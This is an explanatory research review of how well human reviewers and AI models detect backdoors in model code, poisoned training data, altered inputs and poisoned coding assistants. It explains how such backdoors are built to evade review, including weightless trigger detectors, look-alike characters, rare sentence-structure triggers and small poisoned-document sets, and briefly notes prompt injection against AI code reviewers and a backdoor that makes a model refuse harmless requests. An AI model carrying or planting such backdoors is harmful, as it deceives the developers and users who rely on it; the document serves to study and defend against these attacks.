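An architectural backdoor is written into the code that defines a model. Developers can read that code, whereas they can learn little from reading the model's weights, so a careful reviewer has a better chance of finding this kind of backdoor than most other planted behaviour. Two research groups have asked machine learning practitioners to review files that contained one. The practitioners missed it in most reviews, even after a warning.

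### How the backdoor stays hidden

A model's definition file lists the operations that turn an input into an output. Many operations contain weights, which training adjusts. Others, such as taking the largest of several numbers or replacing negative numbers with zero, have no weights, so training does not change them. An attacker can build a backdoor entirely from operations without weights.

Langford and colleagues describe three parts that every such backdoor needs. A detector reads the input and computes a number that is zero unless the trigger is present. A path carries that number to a later point in the model, where another operation combines it with the model's normal calculations. For an ordinary input, this amounts to adding zero or multiplying by one, so the model gives the same answer as the original. When the trigger is present, the number is not zero and the answer changes.

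The paper's example is a camera system that reads number plates on a private road. A frequent user of the road uploads a backdoored model to a public library, and the road's owner downloads it and retrains it on local pictures. Retraining changes the model's weights but not its built-in detector for a certain sticker, so the system still misreads any plate with that sticker beside it.

The first architectural backdoor, which Bober-Irizar and colleagues published in 2023, responded only to a checkerboard pattern and slightly reduced the model's accuracy. Later versions by Langford and colleagues respond to any pattern the attacker chooses and have almost no detectable effect in normal use. When the researchers trained models with and without a backdoor from the same random starting point, the weights were bit-for-bit identical. The backdoored models typically took about 5% longer to run, but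 a user would need a clean copy to notice.

The code itself also contains few signs of a backdoor. Ordinary malicious software has to do something unusual at some point, such as opening a network connection or reading a password file, whereas an architectural backdoor only does arithmetic, like the rest of the file. Langford and colleagues identified 12 types of architectural backdoor, half of which add nine lines or fewer to a file that may have hundreds or thousands of lines.

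Reviewers of most software can ask what each line is for. This is less useful with model code, because designers often keep whatever works best in tests without knowing why it works. Automated design tools add combinations that nobody would have written by hand. As a result, legitimate files contain many unexplained constants and odd sequences of operations, too many for a reviewer to question.

### Eleven reviewers and six backdoored files

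Langford and colleagues recruited 11 people from one university's computer science department: five undergraduates, five PhD candidates and one graduate. In the first part of the study, the participants did not know that any file might be malicious. They saw the code for two models, had a minute to look at each, and said which they preferred and why. Each person made five such choices.

In 36 of the 55 choices, one file had a backdoor and the other was clean. Participants preferred the backdoored file in 12 of these, which is the 33% that the paper reports. The two files in each pair also defined different architectures, so the 33% could reflect the popularity of the architectures alone, rather than any effect of the backdoors. All seven people who compared a backdoored MobileNetV2 with a clean MNASNet chose MNASNet, but the choice was also unanimous in a pair where both files were clean,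 with all ten people choosing ViT over MobileNetV3.

The participants' reasons included simplicity, coding style and whether they had used the architecture before. One person liked a network because it lacked a common component they disliked. Participants rarely remarked on the planted code, and when they did, they usually dismissed it as a part of the network they did not really understand.

In the second part, the researchers explained what architectural backdoors do and warned that the files might contain them. Participants had two minutes to point out anything suspicious in each file, using a standard code editor. The table shows the results.

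| File | Reviews | Found the backdoor | Suspected a harmless part |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ConvNeXt | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GoogLeNet | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| MobileNetV2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| SwinTransformer | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| All backdoored files | 30 | 11 | 17 |
| Eight clean files | 25 | – | 10 |

The paper gives totals of 10 finds and 19 wrong suspicions for the backdoored files, but its own rows add up to 11 and 17. If the rows are correct, there were 11 finds, which also matches the published detection rate of 37% (11 out of 30). Elsewhere the paper reports that participants identified backdoors in 10 out of 55 cases. That rate is much lower mainly because 25 of the 55 reviews were of clean files, which had no backdoors to find.

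The 95% confidence interval for 11 out of 30 runs from 22% to 54%. But the 30 reviews came from 11 people, and reviews by the same person were probably correlated. If that correlation were 0.3, the 30 reviews would provide about as much information as 20 independent ones, and the interval would widen to 19%–58%.

The choice of files matters even more. Reviewers found the backdoor in 73% of reviews of ConvNeXt and EfficientNetV2, but in only 16% of reviews of the other four files. The overall rate could have been much higher or lower with six different backdoors. Treating the six files as a sample of possible backdoors gives a rough interval of about 0% to 67%. Langford and colleagues say the study is too small for statistical inference and should be read as anecdotal evidence. They preferred to cover many architectures rather than test a few thoroughly.

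### What the reviewers wrongly suspected

Participants suspected something in 10 of the 25 reviews of clean files, a false-alarm rate of 40%. The table gives only a range for the matching hit rate, because some participants found the backdoor and also suspected a harmless part of the same file. They suspected something in between 18 and 24 of the 30 reviews of backdoored files, or 60% to 80%, which gives a $d'$ of between 0.5 and 1.1. The reviewers may therefore have had some ability to tell the two groups of files apart. However, this calculation counts suspicion of a harmless part of a backdoored file as a hit, and the two groups contained different architectures.

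Participants most often wrongly suspected code that downloads pre-trained weights from a file-sharing link. The second most common false suspicion was about a few lines that rescale an image's colours using unexplained constants. Participants also wrongly suspected function arguments, random number generators and the code that sets the initial weights.

Many of these suspicions were sensible, since downloaded weights can contain a backdoor and other researchers have shown how to attack image rescaling. Langford and colleagues conclude that people drew on their experience of where vulnerabilities tend to be, and were also wary of anything complex or unfamiliar. Neither habit helps much against a backdoor made of common operations in an unremarkable part of the file.

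The SwinTransformer backdoor relied on letters from other alphabets that look like a Latin "x". Five of the six reviews missed it, even though the editor drew these letters slightly differently and displayed a warning about unusual characters. Developers may have learned to ignore such warnings because they see many about harmless things.

Participants had low confidence in about half of their correct identifications of a backdoor. At work, a developer with a weak suspicion about one line might well not mention it, especially if doing so would delay a project. The 37% may therefore overstate how often the same people would have stopped a backdoored model from being used.

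### Clean and backdoored versions of the same file

*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) gave reviewers a clean and a backdoored version of the same file. This removed the main weakness of the earlier preference test, because the popularity of an architecture could not affect the choice.

The backdoors were in models that handle both images and text. When a chosen word or character appears in the user's text, the added code shifts the model's intermediate calculations in a fixed direction, which changes the answer. One version made a model identify other makes of car as BMWs, and another made it refuse harmless requests. The added code changed about 1% to 1.5% of each file, and the researchers wrote it in the style of the surrounding code.

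The 14 participants were ten PhD students, one master's student and three people from industry. They received four files, a clean and a backdoored version of the code for both Qwen3-VL and BLIP. They had 15 minutes to choose the version they preferred in each pair and give a reason, without knowing about the backdoors. The researchers then told them that a backdoor might be present, described in general terms how it would behave, and gave them another five minutes to find it.

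Eight of the 14 participants preferred the backdoored version of Qwen3-VL, and ten preferred the backdoored version of BLIP. This does not show that people like backdoored code, since coin tosses would produce ten or more choices for the backdoored BLIP file about 9% of the time. But 18 backdoored choices out of 28 are hard to explain if the added code puts people off. Participants mentioned coding style, how the file imported other code, how modular it seemed and what features it appeared to add. Some may have mistaken the backdoor for an improvement.

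None of the 14 participants raised a security concern before the warning, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 19%. After the warning, one participant found the backdoor in the Qwen3-VL file, and nobody found the one in BLIP. The detection rate after the warning was therefore 4% (1 of 28 opportunities), with a confidence interval of roughly 1% to 18%, not adjusted for repeated judgements by the same participants.

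This is well below the 37% in the earlier study, but the gap may be smaller than it looks because most of the earlier finds came from two files. On the other four, reviewers succeeded in 3 of 19 reviews, which could easily differ from the later study's 1 in 28 by chance. The remaining gap might also come from differences in the attacks or the files. Time per file is not a simple explanation, because the later participants had barely more than a minute per file after the warning but had already spent 15 minutes with the same four files.

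Several people again marked harmless parts of the code as suspicious. Briglia and colleagues give no count of these false alarms, so $d'$ cannot be calculated. They also describe their results as qualitative evidence, not a measurement of detection rates in the wider population.

### How narrowing the search helped

Briglia and colleagues point out that their 2026 study was easier than real life in one important respect, because they gave participants the exact files that contained the backdoors. A developer who suspects a downloaded model would first have to work out where to look, including in the model's repository, the general library that runs it, and all the packages on which both depend. If a developer had a 20% chance of opening the right file and a 37% chance of recognising the backdoor in it, the overall chance would be about 7%. The 20% is invented, but any figure below 100% would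 lower the detection rate.

The participants also had a clean copy of each file, so a line-by-line comparison would have shown them the added code. Thirteen of the 14 either did not make this comparison or did not recognise what they found.

Some developers could make the same comparison in practice. Someone who downloads a modified version of a well-known model can often get the original publisher's file too. Not every difference will be suspicious, since independent implementations of the same architecture often vary. Langford and colleagues note that a widely used version of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, differs from the design in the original paper. Even so, checking 20 changed lines is much easier than checking 2,000. The method fails if the architecture is new or if the attacker has tampered with the original.

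Langford and colleagues suggest another way to narrow the search. The attacker does not know what weights the victim's training will produce, so the detector has to work on values whose meaning does not depend on those weights. These are usually the raw input or the final output, and sometimes the result of layers that training leaves unchanged. A typical file handles them in only a few places. A reviewer can follow the raw input from where it enters the model to the first trainable layer and check that nothing else uses it along the way. The participants in the two studies were not told to do this, so it is unclear how much it would help.

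Defenders may also be able to disable the backdoor without finding it. Langford and colleagues placed a small trainable layer before the model and another after it. The first layer slightly distorts every input, including the trigger, so the detector no longer recognises the pattern. This disrupted the backdoors they tested but slightly reduced the model's accuracy. They still think the best protection is provenance, a reliable record of who wrote each part of a model and whether anyone has changed it since.

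### Do practitioners look for such attacks at all?

In both studies, participants were asked to open the code. Many developers never do, because they can download and start a model with one command. Hugging Face's software requires them to switch on a setting before it runs a publisher's own code. But Briglia and colleagues found that popular models from Microsoft and Salesforce need the same setting, so a request to enable it is little evidence that a model is malicious.

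Interviews suggest that practitioners do not think much about attacks on the model itself. For *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people who worked on machine learning at companies with fewer than 200 employees, for about 40 minutes each. More than half were managers. The interviewers asked them to draw their system, say what could threaten it, and then discuss some specific attacks.

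All 15 participants mentioned conventional security measures, such as passwords or encryption. Only eight mentioned anything that makes attacks on a model harder, and they had often introduced it for other reasons. For example, some had people check the model's results to improve quality and had not thought of this as a defence.

The participants also tended to interpret unfamiliar attacks as familiar ones. When the interviewers mentioned backdoors, one person thought of Python modules that are "somewhat wicked". Another assumed that poisoning a model would require breaking into Google's cloud. The first idea is fairly accurate for an architectural backdoor, which does come as Python code. But someone checking a module for malicious behaviour would probably look for data theft or unexpected network traffic, which an architectural backdoor doesn't produce.

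Seven of the 15 doubted that attackers had the motive or ability to carry out such attacks. One of them, who worked in medicine, could not see what anyone would gain by fooling the model. Four thought security was somebody else's responsibility, and nine believed they already had defences. Bieringer and colleagues did not test whether those defences worked.

This lack of concern may have been reasonable. The only real attacks that participants reported were semi-automated fraud by criminals who exploited gaps in an AI system or the process around it, probably without knowing that such attacks were a field of research. A small company faces many threats that are more common. The interviews are more than five years old, and awareness may have grown since, but they fit the behaviour of the 14 reviewers in 2026, none of whom thought of security until somebody mentioned it.

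Large companies could be different, but there is less evidence about them. Bieringer and colleagues approached two multinationals, and both declined after internal risk assessments. Mink and colleagues later carried out an interview study in industry, titled with a participant's words, "Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy". Langford and colleagues cite it as evidence that security awareness in machine learning is lacking.

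### How malware analysts compare

Malware analysts' job is to judge whether unknown programs are malicious, so their results give some idea of what training and better evidence can achieve. In *Humans vs. Machines in Malware Classification* (Aonzo, Han and colleagues, 2023), 38 experts and 72 novices played an online game in which each classified 20 Windows programs, 11 malicious and 9 harmless. Players worked from reports of each file's properties and its behaviour on an isolated test machine, not from the program's code, and lost a point for each section of the report they opened.

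The experts classified an average of 16.1 programs correctly and the novices 13.7. The experts took 29 minutes and the novices 44. On average, experts missed 1.7 of the malicious programs and wrongly flagged 2.3 of the harmless ones, which gives a hit rate of about 85%, a false-alarm rate of about 26% and a $d'$ of 1.7. Novices missed 2.8 and wrongly flagged 3.9, which gives a $d'$ of about 0.8.

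Expertise helped, but none of the 110 players got all 20 right. Each of the five experts with at least ten years' experience made two or three mistakes. Among all the experts, Aonzo and colleagues found no significant correlation between years of experience and results.

The players' mistakes resemble those of the code reviewers. Over 60% of experts misjudged three of the programs, and two of those were harmless but did things that malware also does. One was a component of a video game, a type of software that often disguises its code to prevent copying. The other was a keyboard shortcut tool, which has to intercept keystrokes, as a password-stealing program would. Many players were also overconfident. About half, experts and novices alike, gave more wrong answers than answers they had described as unsure.

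Malware analysts have a large advantage over people who review model code. Aonzo and colleagues made sure every report contained enough information for a correct answer, and the players, especially the experts, relied heavily on what the programs did when they ran. A backdoored model does nothing unusual when it runs unless the tester happens to supply the trigger, so reviewers have to rely on the code alone. A machine learning specialist with an analyst's training would probably do better than the students in the two code studies, but expecting a $d'$ of 1.7 would be optimistic.

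Five antivirus programs had wrongly flagged one of the harmless files in the game. Among players who looked at those results, 82% of the experts still called the file harmless, but only about a third of the novices did. An inexperienced developer who asks an AI model to check code may be misled in the same way by a confident false alarm.

### Language models as reviewers

An AI model can read a long file quickly and does not get bored, so it is an obvious candidate for this work. In January 2024, Langford and colleagues gave their six backdoored files to two chatbots. GPT-3.5 failed almost completely, while Google's Bard identified the backdoor in about half of the files. The researchers concluded that language models can outperform people, but both chatbots also listed several suspicious parts in each of two clean files. Both chatbots are long obsolete, so the test provides almost no evidence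 about current models.

A benchmark from April 2026 gives a better picture, although it concerns a different kind of tampering. *Research Sabotage in ML Codebases* describes nine machine learning projects, each with an honest version and one or two versions altered to reverse the main finding. Reviewers received a paper and its code, with a 50% chance that the code had been sabotaged. They estimated the probability of sabotage and suggested up to five corrections.

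The results use AUROC, the chance that a reviewer gives a randomly chosen sabotaged project a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.77 ($d'$ of about 1.0), and its first suggested correction was right for 42% of the sabotaged projects. Human reviewers scored 0.68 ($d'$ of about 0.7), and their first suggestion was right 38% of the time.

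The human reviewers had two hours, the help of language models and the results of an earlier review by GPT-5.2. They said they relied heavily on the models to understand the code, so their score measures people and AI working together. Even with this help, they did not do better than the best model, and it is unclear how well they would have done without it.

Reviewers' success depended heavily on the type of sabotage. Gemini almost always included the right correction among its five suggestions when the sabotage was an error in the code or mathematics. All reviewers did worse when it was a poor but defensible choice in the design of the experiment, and the benchmark's creators think that leaving out a crucial step is the hardest type to notice. An architectural backdoor adds code that a reviewer could find, but that code contains no error and does not affect the results of a normal run.

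Most of the difficulty came from harmless oddities, as it did for the human reviewers in the other studies. Real research code contains bugs and questionable decisions, and finding something strange was often easier than deciding whether anyone had meant harm by it. Gemini flagged nearly everything as suspicious, often with more than 90% confidence. Claude Opus 4.6 made the opposite mistake and usually put the chance of sabotage below 50%, even when it had suggested the right correction. The human reviewers differed widely in how suspicious they were, which lowered their combined score.

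*AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a monthly research review, notes that one person created all the human-made sabotage in this small benchmark. It adds that the models may have seen the published papers during training, which would inflate their scores.

AI agents have also searched for backdoors in compiled programs, which consist of machine code that people can hardly read. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026), in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, gave agents standard tools for analysing such programs but no source code. To succeed, an agent had to identify the backdoor and its location. Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 49% of the time in these tests, with a false-alarm rate of 17%. A version of GPT-5.2 made for programming succeeded 46% of the time and raised no false alarms.

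That second result, if it held up, would be much more useful for screening many files, where false alarms would otherwise far outnumber real finds. But only some of the benchmark's 33 tasks use clean programs, so the true false-alarm rate could be well above zero.

In this benchmark, the best model from March 2025 found 21% of the backdoors, and the best from February 2026 found 49%. Developers have since released stronger models, so these figures probably understate what AI reviewers can do now. But neither benchmark included architectural backdoors, and attackers can also use the latest models to test whether their code looks innocent.

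Using an AI to review code adds a risk, because the code can contain instructions aimed at the AI. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* reports an attack in which merely asking an AI coding agent to assess a third-party library let the attacker run programs on the user's computer.

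## Looking for poisoned training examples and altered inputs

An attacker who cannot change a model's code may still add examples to its training data, for instance by publishing web pages or by working for a company that supplies data. One possible defence is for people to inspect the training examples, as well as the inputs that the finished model receives, where a backdoor's trigger eventually has to appear. In experiments, participants spot crude alterations nearly every time but miss most of the subtlest ones, and many real datasets are too large for anyone to inspect in full.

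### What gives a poisoned example away

The simplest sign of tampering is a visible mark. BadNets, an early image backdoor, puts a small black-and-white square in the corner of each poisoned picture. Later attacks spread the change over the whole picture. In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) warp each image slightly, on the theory that people are bad at noticing small changes in shape.

A wrong label can also reveal a poisoned example. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) describes a tweet full of hate speech labelled "no hate speech", which a reader could easily find suspicious. Clean-label attacks avoid this by adding the trigger only to examples for which the attacker's chosen label is already correct. These attacks are harder to carry out because the model can predict the label from the rest of the example,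 so it is less likely to learn the trigger.

In text, an inspector can look for odd wording. Early attacks inserted a meaningless word such as "bb", or the same stray sentence, into every poisoned example. *Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021) instead used a rare sentence structure as the trigger, rewriting sentences to open with a subordinate clause, as in "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure." The poisoned sentences in *SteganoBackdoor* (Xue, Zhang and Xie, 2025) train a model to react to a name, such as James Bond, that none of them contains.

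Attackers who remove one cue often leave another. The poisoned sentences in *Hidden Killer* have no strange words, but many have the wrong label. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) measured ten image backdoors and found that clean-label attacks, which keep the correct labels, tended to change the picture more than most others. WaNet changed the picture very little but left clearer traces inside the model. Some attacks use a fainter mark in the training data than in the inputs that later set off the backdoor, so somebody checking live inputs might catch an attack that a data inspector missed.

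### Auditors with and without the original image

Liu and colleagues ran the largest study of whether people notice altered images. They applied 20 published attacks to six image collections, which included traffic signs, house numbers and everyday objects. Ten were backdoors and ten were evasion attacks, which alter an input to fool a model that nobody has tampered with. Senior and graduate computer science students at three institutions returned 1,526 questionnaires, each with 20 images or pairs of images.

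The questionnaires represented auditors with three levels of knowledge. Informed auditors saw each image beside its original and said whether the two looked identical. Knowledgeable auditors saw three clean images from the same collection and then judged other images one at a time. Referenceless auditors judged images with nothing to compare them to.

| Auditor | Altered images flagged | Clean images flagged | Square patch flagged | WaNet flagged |
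|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 75.9% | 5.2% | 98.9% | 28.5% |
| Knowledgeable | 62.2% | 12.5% | 99.1% | 17.8% |
| Referenceless | 67.9% | 23.7% | 98.6% | 32.6% |

Liu and colleagues had expected the referenceless group to do worst. Because this group flagged more altered images than the knowledgeable group, the researchers rejected the idea that people who do not know the dataset are more likely to miss attacks. But the referenceless group also flagged nearly twice as many clean images. People without references were more inclined to flag images in general but worse at telling altered images from clean ones. Their calculated sensitivity ($d'$) was about 1.2, compared with 1.5 for people who had the three reference images.

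The reference images helped mainly by showing people what normal images looked like. In one collection of handwritten digits on busy coloured backgrounds, participants flagged 49% of clean images without references and 30% with them. For large photographs of everyday objects, the rate was below 5.5% in every condition, presumably because people already know what such photographs look like.

Having the exact original helps most when an alteration looks natural. One backdoor used an Instagram colour filter as its trigger, and participants noticed the filter in 98.6% of side-by-side comparisons but in only 33% to 39% of judgements without the original. However, an auditor who has the original file doesn't need to inspect it by eye, because a computer can compare the two files and find a single changed pixel. The other two conditions are therefore more relevant to human inspection.

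In those conditions, participants flagged WaNet images only slightly more often than clean ones ($d'$ between 0.2 and 0.3). Most other attacks, including the clean-label ones, were much easier to see.

Participants knew they were looking for altered images, and 90% of the side-by-side pairs contained one, so these rates are probably higher than an auditor would achieve at work.

### Stealth tests in attack papers

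Researchers who publish a new attack often include a short test in which people try to spot it. Nguyen and Tran made an altered copy of each of 25 traffic sign pictures, explained to 40 people how the attack worked, and asked them which of the 50 images were genuine. Participants accepted 38.6% of the altered images as genuine and rejected 17.4% of the genuine ones.

Participants caught 61% of the altered images, with a $d'$ of about 1.2, which contradicts Nguyen and Tran's conclusion that the images are "undetectable by humans". Nguyen and Tran describe the 38.6% that participants missed as not far from the 50% expected from guessing. But people who guessed would also have judged half of the clean images to be altered, and these participants did so for about a sixth. The test does support the more modest claim that bending an image is much harder to notice than the four older alterations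 they tested, for which participants got at most 7.7% of all answers wrong.

Oddly, the independent test by Liu and colleagues supports WaNet's stealth more strongly than the original paper's test does. This is most likely because Nguyen and Tran taught their participants what to look for, such as a circular sign that was not quite round. Their participants also saw both versions of every sign somewhere in the set. If the teaching made most of the difference, knowing which attack to expect could help auditors greatly, but auditors seldom have this information.

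Qi and colleagues tested *Hidden Killer* on sentences from film reviews, with 40 poisoned sentences among 160 normal ones. Three annotators judged whether each sentence was human-written or machine-altered, and the majority decided. The paper reports the result as an F1 score, which combines hits, false alarms and misses:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{hits}}{2 \times \text{hits} + \text{false alarms} + \text{misses}}.$$

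On a scale where 1 is perfect, the annotators scored 0.87 for poisoned text with a stray sentence inserted, 0.73 for text with a stray word and 0.10 for text with the rare structure. The published scores imply that they caught 29 of the 40 sentences with a stray word, but only about two of the 40 with the rare structure. They also flagged almost none of the normal sentences in the rare-structure test, so they may have been reluctant to flag anything that was not plainly broken.

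The majority vote also makes the attack look stealthier. If each annotator independently had a 14% chance of flagging a poisoned sentence, at least two of the three would flag the same one only about 5% of the time, which is roughly the observed rate. A security team would probably want to know about any sentence that even one reader found strange.

Some of the poisoned sentences printed in the paper are clumsy, such as "That the film is less than 90 minutes, it doesn't matter." *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool* (2023), which proposes a rival attack, reports that the sentence structure has a "stand-out" effect. Even so, *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) still describes the attack as stealthy.

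F1 scores can also mislead in other ways. *CAT* (2024) asked three computer vision experts to find 30 attacked samples among 60, using lists of the features a model had recognised in pictures of birds. Their F1 scores were 0.674, 0.340 and 0.061. Flagging all 60 samples would have scored 0.667, so even the best score is no evidence of skill. The lowest score corresponds to one hit and two false alarms, which means that expert flagged only three samples.

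F1 also falls when poisoned items become rarer, even if people are just as good at finding them. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) studies false reports planted in a collection that a medical AI system retrieves from. Two PhD candidates in medicine searched sets of 200 texts for them. When 20, 10, 5 and 2 texts were poisoned, their average F1 scores were 0.49, 0.37, 0.23 and 0.09. People who always caught 70% of poisoned texts and wrongly flagged 12% of clean ones, a $d'$ of 1.7 where 0 is chance, would have scored almost the same (0.50, 0.35, 0.22 and 0.10). The fall in F1 is therefore weak evidence for the paper's claim that the attack is especially hard to spot at low rates.

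When people must pick the poisoned item from a small group, the result doesn't depend on how readily they flag items as suspicious. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) tested 20 people this way. They knew the typical signs of a trigger and chose one image out of five in 200 groups per dataset, but did no better than guessing. This is stronger evidence of stealth than the other tests provide, though it covers only one method and images its inventors generated.

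Detection rates for one attack are a poor guide to those for others. In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025), 34 students tried to identify which of five texts contained a trigger. They did worse than chance for two backdoors triggered by a topic, but 97% were right for one triggered by an out-of-place sentence. The researchers could make such sentences less conspicuous by rewording them, as a real attacker presumably would.

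Tests by an attack's inventors can therefore show that it is harder to notice than older ones, but seldom that people cannot detect it. The inventors choose the examples, the briefing and the measure, and they have an interest in the result. Replacing the participants with software does not solve this problem. *AutoBackdoor* (2025) had GPT-4 rate how suspicious its poisoned texts looked, and many image attacks rely on numerical measures of similarity. Liu and colleagues compared 24 such measures with people's judgements. Eleven closely matched how well people detected changes when they could see the original image, but none did when people had only reference images or nothing to compare with.

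### One poisoned sentence among 100

Xue and colleagues also tested whether people could spot their attack, but drew no conclusion from the result. They took one poisoned sentence that had passed all their automated defences, "The micromanagement from Alberta creates endless conflict", and mixed it with 99 clean sentences from a set of film reviews. Six PhD students in machine learning, who had carefully read the paper and knew the dataset, looked for poisoned examples with no time limit. They did not know how many there were, if any. Two of the six found the sentence.

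Xue and colleagues give two reasons for not relying on this result. Six people are too few, since the 95% interval for two out of six runs from 10% to 70%. The share of poisoned sentences, one in 100, was also artificially high. The attack itself used 50 poisoned examples in a training set of about 67,000, or one in 1,350. They suggest that a realistic test would hide the surviving examples in the whole training set, ask people to clean it, and count false alarms as well as hits. At ten seconds a sentence, this would take each participant about 187 hours.

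There are two other reasons for caution. The paper does not report how many clean sentences participants flagged, so readers cannot calculate $d'$. Participants also could not see the labels. In the poisoned training set, this complaint about endless conflict is labelled "positive", which might have revealed that it was poisoned.

All six students knew about the attack in detail and had far more time per sentence than a working data reviewer would, yet four of them missed the poisoned sentence. This suggests that some poisoned text can pass a careful reading, though one sentence is not enough to show how common such text is.

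### Debugging a model without suspecting an attack

In all of these tests, participants knew that something might be wrong with the examples. *Image Scaling Attack Simulation* (Kelly, Flanery and Chamon, 2024) tested people who did not know this. The attack exploits the way training software shrinks pictures to a standard size. The attacker hides the pixels of one picture inside another, so that a person viewing the full-size file sees a dog while the model receives a cat.

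The 78 qualifying participants, mostly students, had to explain why a model was bad at telling cats from dogs. They saw a description of the model and some of its training images, all altered by the researchers. On average, participants ranked the images as the most likely cause. But only two of the 78 said the images had been tampered with, and five more mentioned visual noise. Others thought, for example, that the dogs looked too much like cats.

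After the researchers revealed the attack, 49% of participants said they had considered the possibility of one, but only two had mentioned an attack in their original answers. Hindsight probably explains part of the gap. Some participants may also have suspected an attack without writing it down, in which case a colleague reading their answers would not have learned of it.

Participants then learned what traces the attack leaves and looked for three altered images among seven. On average they marked 57% of the altered images and 37% of the clean ones, a $d'$ of only 0.5. Kelly and colleagues chose contrasting pairs of pictures, which leave more obvious traces, so a careful attacker would be harder to catch. Participants who had just heard of the attack for the first time flagged more images, both altered and clean, than those who already knew about it. The warning seems to have made them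 more suspicious without reliably helping them find the altered images.

### What it costs to read the data

One person spending ten seconds on each example would need about 2,800 hours to read a million examples, or roughly a year and a half of full-time work. At the €9 an hour that Li and colleagues paid their crowdworkers, this would cost about €25,000, or three times as much if three people checked each example. A large company could easily afford this for an important dataset.

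The quality of the work would be a bigger problem. Liu and colleagues first tried to run their study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, where they paid for 200 questionnaires from workers with approval rates above 95%. The workers called about half of the pairs different, whether the images were identical or completely unlike each other, so the researchers stopped using the platform. Even the students, who took the task seriously, typically spent only three to five seconds on each image or pair.

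Reading a random 1% of the data is much cheaper. Suppose a million examples include 250 poisoned ones. Each poisoned example has a 99% chance of staying out of the sample, so the chance that the sample contains at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{250} \approx 92\%.$$

The sample would take 28 hours to read but would contain only two or three poisoned examples on average. If the reader recognises each with probability $h$, the chance of catching at least one is $1 - (1 - 0.01h)^{250}$. This is 57% if $h$ is one in three, as in the small test by Xue and colleagues, and 12% if $h$ is 5%, as in the test of *Hidden Killer*.

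False alarms would far outnumber the poisoned examples found. A reader who matched the hit and false-alarm rates of Liu and colleagues' knowledgeable auditors would flag about 1,250 clean examples in the sample and one or two poisoned ones, so fewer than one flag in 800 would be correct.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents were too few. Attackers therefore do not need to poison a fixed share of the data, and their documents become harder to find as datasets grow.

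For the largest model, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, there were roughly 155 million of them, and each would take about five minutes to read. A 1% sample would have a 92% chance of containing a poisoned document, but reading it would take one person about 75 years of full-time work. A team that read 10,000 documents would have a 1.6% chance of finding a poisoned one.

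Each poisoned document in this experiment ended in several hundred randomly chosen words or word fragments. Anyone who opened one would see that it was junk, but might not recognise it as an attack, because the web contains plenty of other junk. Human readers would be unlikely to notice the documents mainly because they were so rare.

Reviewers could do better by looking for patterns across a dataset instead of judging examples one at a time. In *Hidden Killer*, the trigger structure occurred in 0.01% of the original training sentences, and the attack rewrote 20% to 30% of the training sentences to use it. Counting sentence structures would reveal that increase, even if every sentence looked natural on its own. The poisoned sentences in Xue and colleagues' attack, however, share no such structure, and many also got past automated filters.

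## Developers who use a poisoned coding assistant

When poisoned training examples get past readers and filters, the people who use the finished model have the last chance to stop the attack. Software developers who use a coding assistant can read every suggestion before it becomes part of a program. When researchers gave ten professional developers a poisoned assistant that wrote code on request, its insecure suggestions still ended up in their finished code in 33 of 40 possible cases.

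### How a poisoned suggestion reaches a developer

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to poison a coding assistant. An attacker can publish many open-source projects that contain insecure code, in the hope that the maker of an assistant will train on them. Or the attacker can train a poisoned model and upload it to a public hub, where somebody may build it into a product. The researchers fine-tuned CodeGen, a freely available 6.1-billion-parameter model, on insecure examples, which took about 28 hours on four graphics cards. They then put the model into a working extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor.

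The triggers were terms that developers would use anyway when they need the kind of code the attacker wants to weaken, such as "sql query" or the name of an encryption function. Testers would therefore set off the backdoor often, but they would still have to recognise the suggested code as bad. This is hard because the code encrypts the data or fetches the right records, as the developer asked, and passes any functional test.

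Coding assistants also often write insecure code when no attacker is involved. Oh and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GitHub Copilot, a widely used assistant, wrote 1,689 programs for security-sensitive situations, and about 40% of them were vulnerable. A developer who spots a flaw in a suggestion therefore has little reason to think that anyone planted it.

### What developers say they trust

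Oh and colleagues first surveyed 238 people, about 90% of them students. Of all participants, 83% had been paid to program and 95% had used an AI coding tool. The researchers distinguished code completion, which finishes what the developer is typing, from code generation, which writes a passage of code from an English description. About 51% said they often or always trusted completion tools, compared with 12% for generation tools.

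Their reasons were mostly about whether the code worked. Only three people gave security as a reason to distrust either kind of tool. In an email follow-up, 92% of those who replied did not know what a poisoning attack was.

The survey also included a short security quiz in which participants had to point out the vulnerable lines in two pieces of code. Of these participants, 41% found a mistake in the handling of a secret key, 18% found a mistake in encryption, and 8% found both. Those who reported security experience did only slightly better, but they were more willing to trust AI-written code.

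### Thirty professionals and four planted flaws

Oh and colleagues recruited 30 developers from three companies for the laboratory study. The developers had an average of ten years' programming experience, and twelve worked mainly in cybersecurity. Ten participants used the poisoned model as a generation tool, ten used it as a completion tool, and ten had no AI tool. Each group included four of the security experts. Participants could search the web and did not know the study was about poisoning.

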